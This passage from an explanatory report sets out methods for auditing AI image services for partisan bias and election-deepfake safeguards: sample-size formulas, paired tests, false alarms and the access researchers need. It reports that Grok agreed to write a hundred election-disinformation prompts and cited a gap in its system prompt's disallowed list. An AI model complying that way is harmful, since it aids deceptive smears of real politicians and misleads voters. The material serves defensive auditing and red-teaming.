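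The auditors should repeat the audit every month or so, and again after a new model or a large news event. They need a fixed set of requests to detect changes and a fresh set to detect memorising, because a company may train on any request it has seen. The fresh set should also follow the news. Researchers studying the 2024 election drew their list of possible vice-presidential candidates from news reports at the time, so it reflected what users might have asked for that week.

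Each record should include the date, country, model and mode. The Brennan Center found the difference between ChatGPT's fast and slow modes only because it tested both. If it had averaged the results, a service with one strict mode and one lax one would have looked moderately careful, even though users could choose the lax mode.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose the auditors want to know whether a service refuses more requests about one party than about another. They want to detect a difference between 60% and 50%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For two separate groups of requests, the usual formula is

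**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here n is the number of requests in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 requests per group and 770 altogether. To detect a difference between 0.55 and 0.5, the auditors would need about 1,560 requests per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

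Pairing can reduce these numbers a great deal. In a paired audit, the same scene appears once with a senator from each party. Many scenes will get the same answer for both senators because the service always allows or always refuses them, and those pairs contain no evidence of unequal treatment. The auditors look at the pairs with different answers and check whether the refusals fall on one party more often than chance would explain. McNemar's test uses this idea, and OpenAI used the test to compare its old and new models on the same prompts.

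Suppose the service answers the two requests differently in 20% of pairs, refusing only the request about Vale's party in 15% of all pairs and only the one about Oakes's in 5%. The overall refusal rates still differ by ten points, but the auditors now need only about 155 pairs, or 310 requests instead of 770. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, half of the pairs would differ and the auditors would need about 390 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of requests. Pairing helps only when the two requests are alike apart from the feature under test.

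Auditors learn more from writing new prompts than from repeating the same ones. If they write 38 prompts for each party and send each prompt ten times, they make 380 requests per party. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, those requests carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. A few repetitions are still useful because they show how much of an apparent change between months could be chance.

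Detecting a difference in how the rule works for each party requires more data than detecting a difference in refusals. The auditors have to compare the gap in refusal rates between believable and impossible scenes for Vale's party with the same gap for Oakes's. If all four refusal rates are near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference between the gaps takes about 785 unpaired requests in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total for one service in one country.

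Splitting the results also produces false alarms. An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists. The auditors should name their main comparisons before they start and treat any other differences they find as hypotheses to test in the next round. OpenAI's card has this weakness because it makes dozens of comparisons between models without adjusting for their number.

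### What outsiders need to see

Anyone with an account can measure what a service does, but finding out why usually takes the company's help. Grok is a partial exception because, according to Norden, xAI had posted its system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions, on the software site GitHub. The prompt's list of disallowed activities left out election disinformation. Grok's reply cited this gap when it agreed to write the hundred prompts, which gave the researchers a likely explanation for its answer. In a later run, Grok still wrote the prompts but its reply no longer mentioned the gap, which suggests that the wording of the list wasn't the only cause.

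To audit a plausibility rule, auditors would need more than a public account provides. The company should give them the written policy, the prediction of whether people would believe each requested image, and any facts about the person that the monitor received. If the service allowed a misleading lunchbox picture, they could then tell whether the monitor had misapplied the policy or lacked information about Vale's latest vote. They would also need to know which check blocked a request and to see the prompt after any rewriting. A fixed copy of the system would let them repeat a test without an update changing the result.

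Auditors also need the company's permission. Someone who sends hundreds of requests for pictures of politicians taking bribes looks just like someone planning a smear, and the company may close the account halfway through the test. But if the company knows which accounts belong to auditors, it could treat those accounts more carefully than ordinary ones. One solution is for the company to promise in writing not to punish approved researchers, who then use ordinary accounts and identify them only after the test.

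The number of real users the service wrongly blocks depends on what people ask for, so auditors can't measure it with invented requests. They would have to review a random sample of real requests, both blocked and allowed. Those requests can be private, so the company should remove users' names and let the auditors read the sample on the company's computers. The people shown in uploaded photographs also need protection, since they never agreed to the upload or the audit.

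Companies have little obligation to provide such access. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that reviewed six social media platforms before the 2026 midterms, said researchers had little or no access to the platforms' AI systems and the United States had no framework requiring the platforms to disclose information or assess risks, according to EconoTimes. The review covered platforms rather than image services, but two of the companies, Meta and X, have offered image generators.

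An audit of believable accusations produces believable fakes whenever the service fails, so auditors should store the pictures securely and delete them once the judges have finished. They can publish the counts, categories and method, and send the prompts that caused failures only to the company. That also keeps the fresh set usable, although other researchers then can't check the prompts for bias. A second team could inspect the prompts under the same conditions before the results come out.
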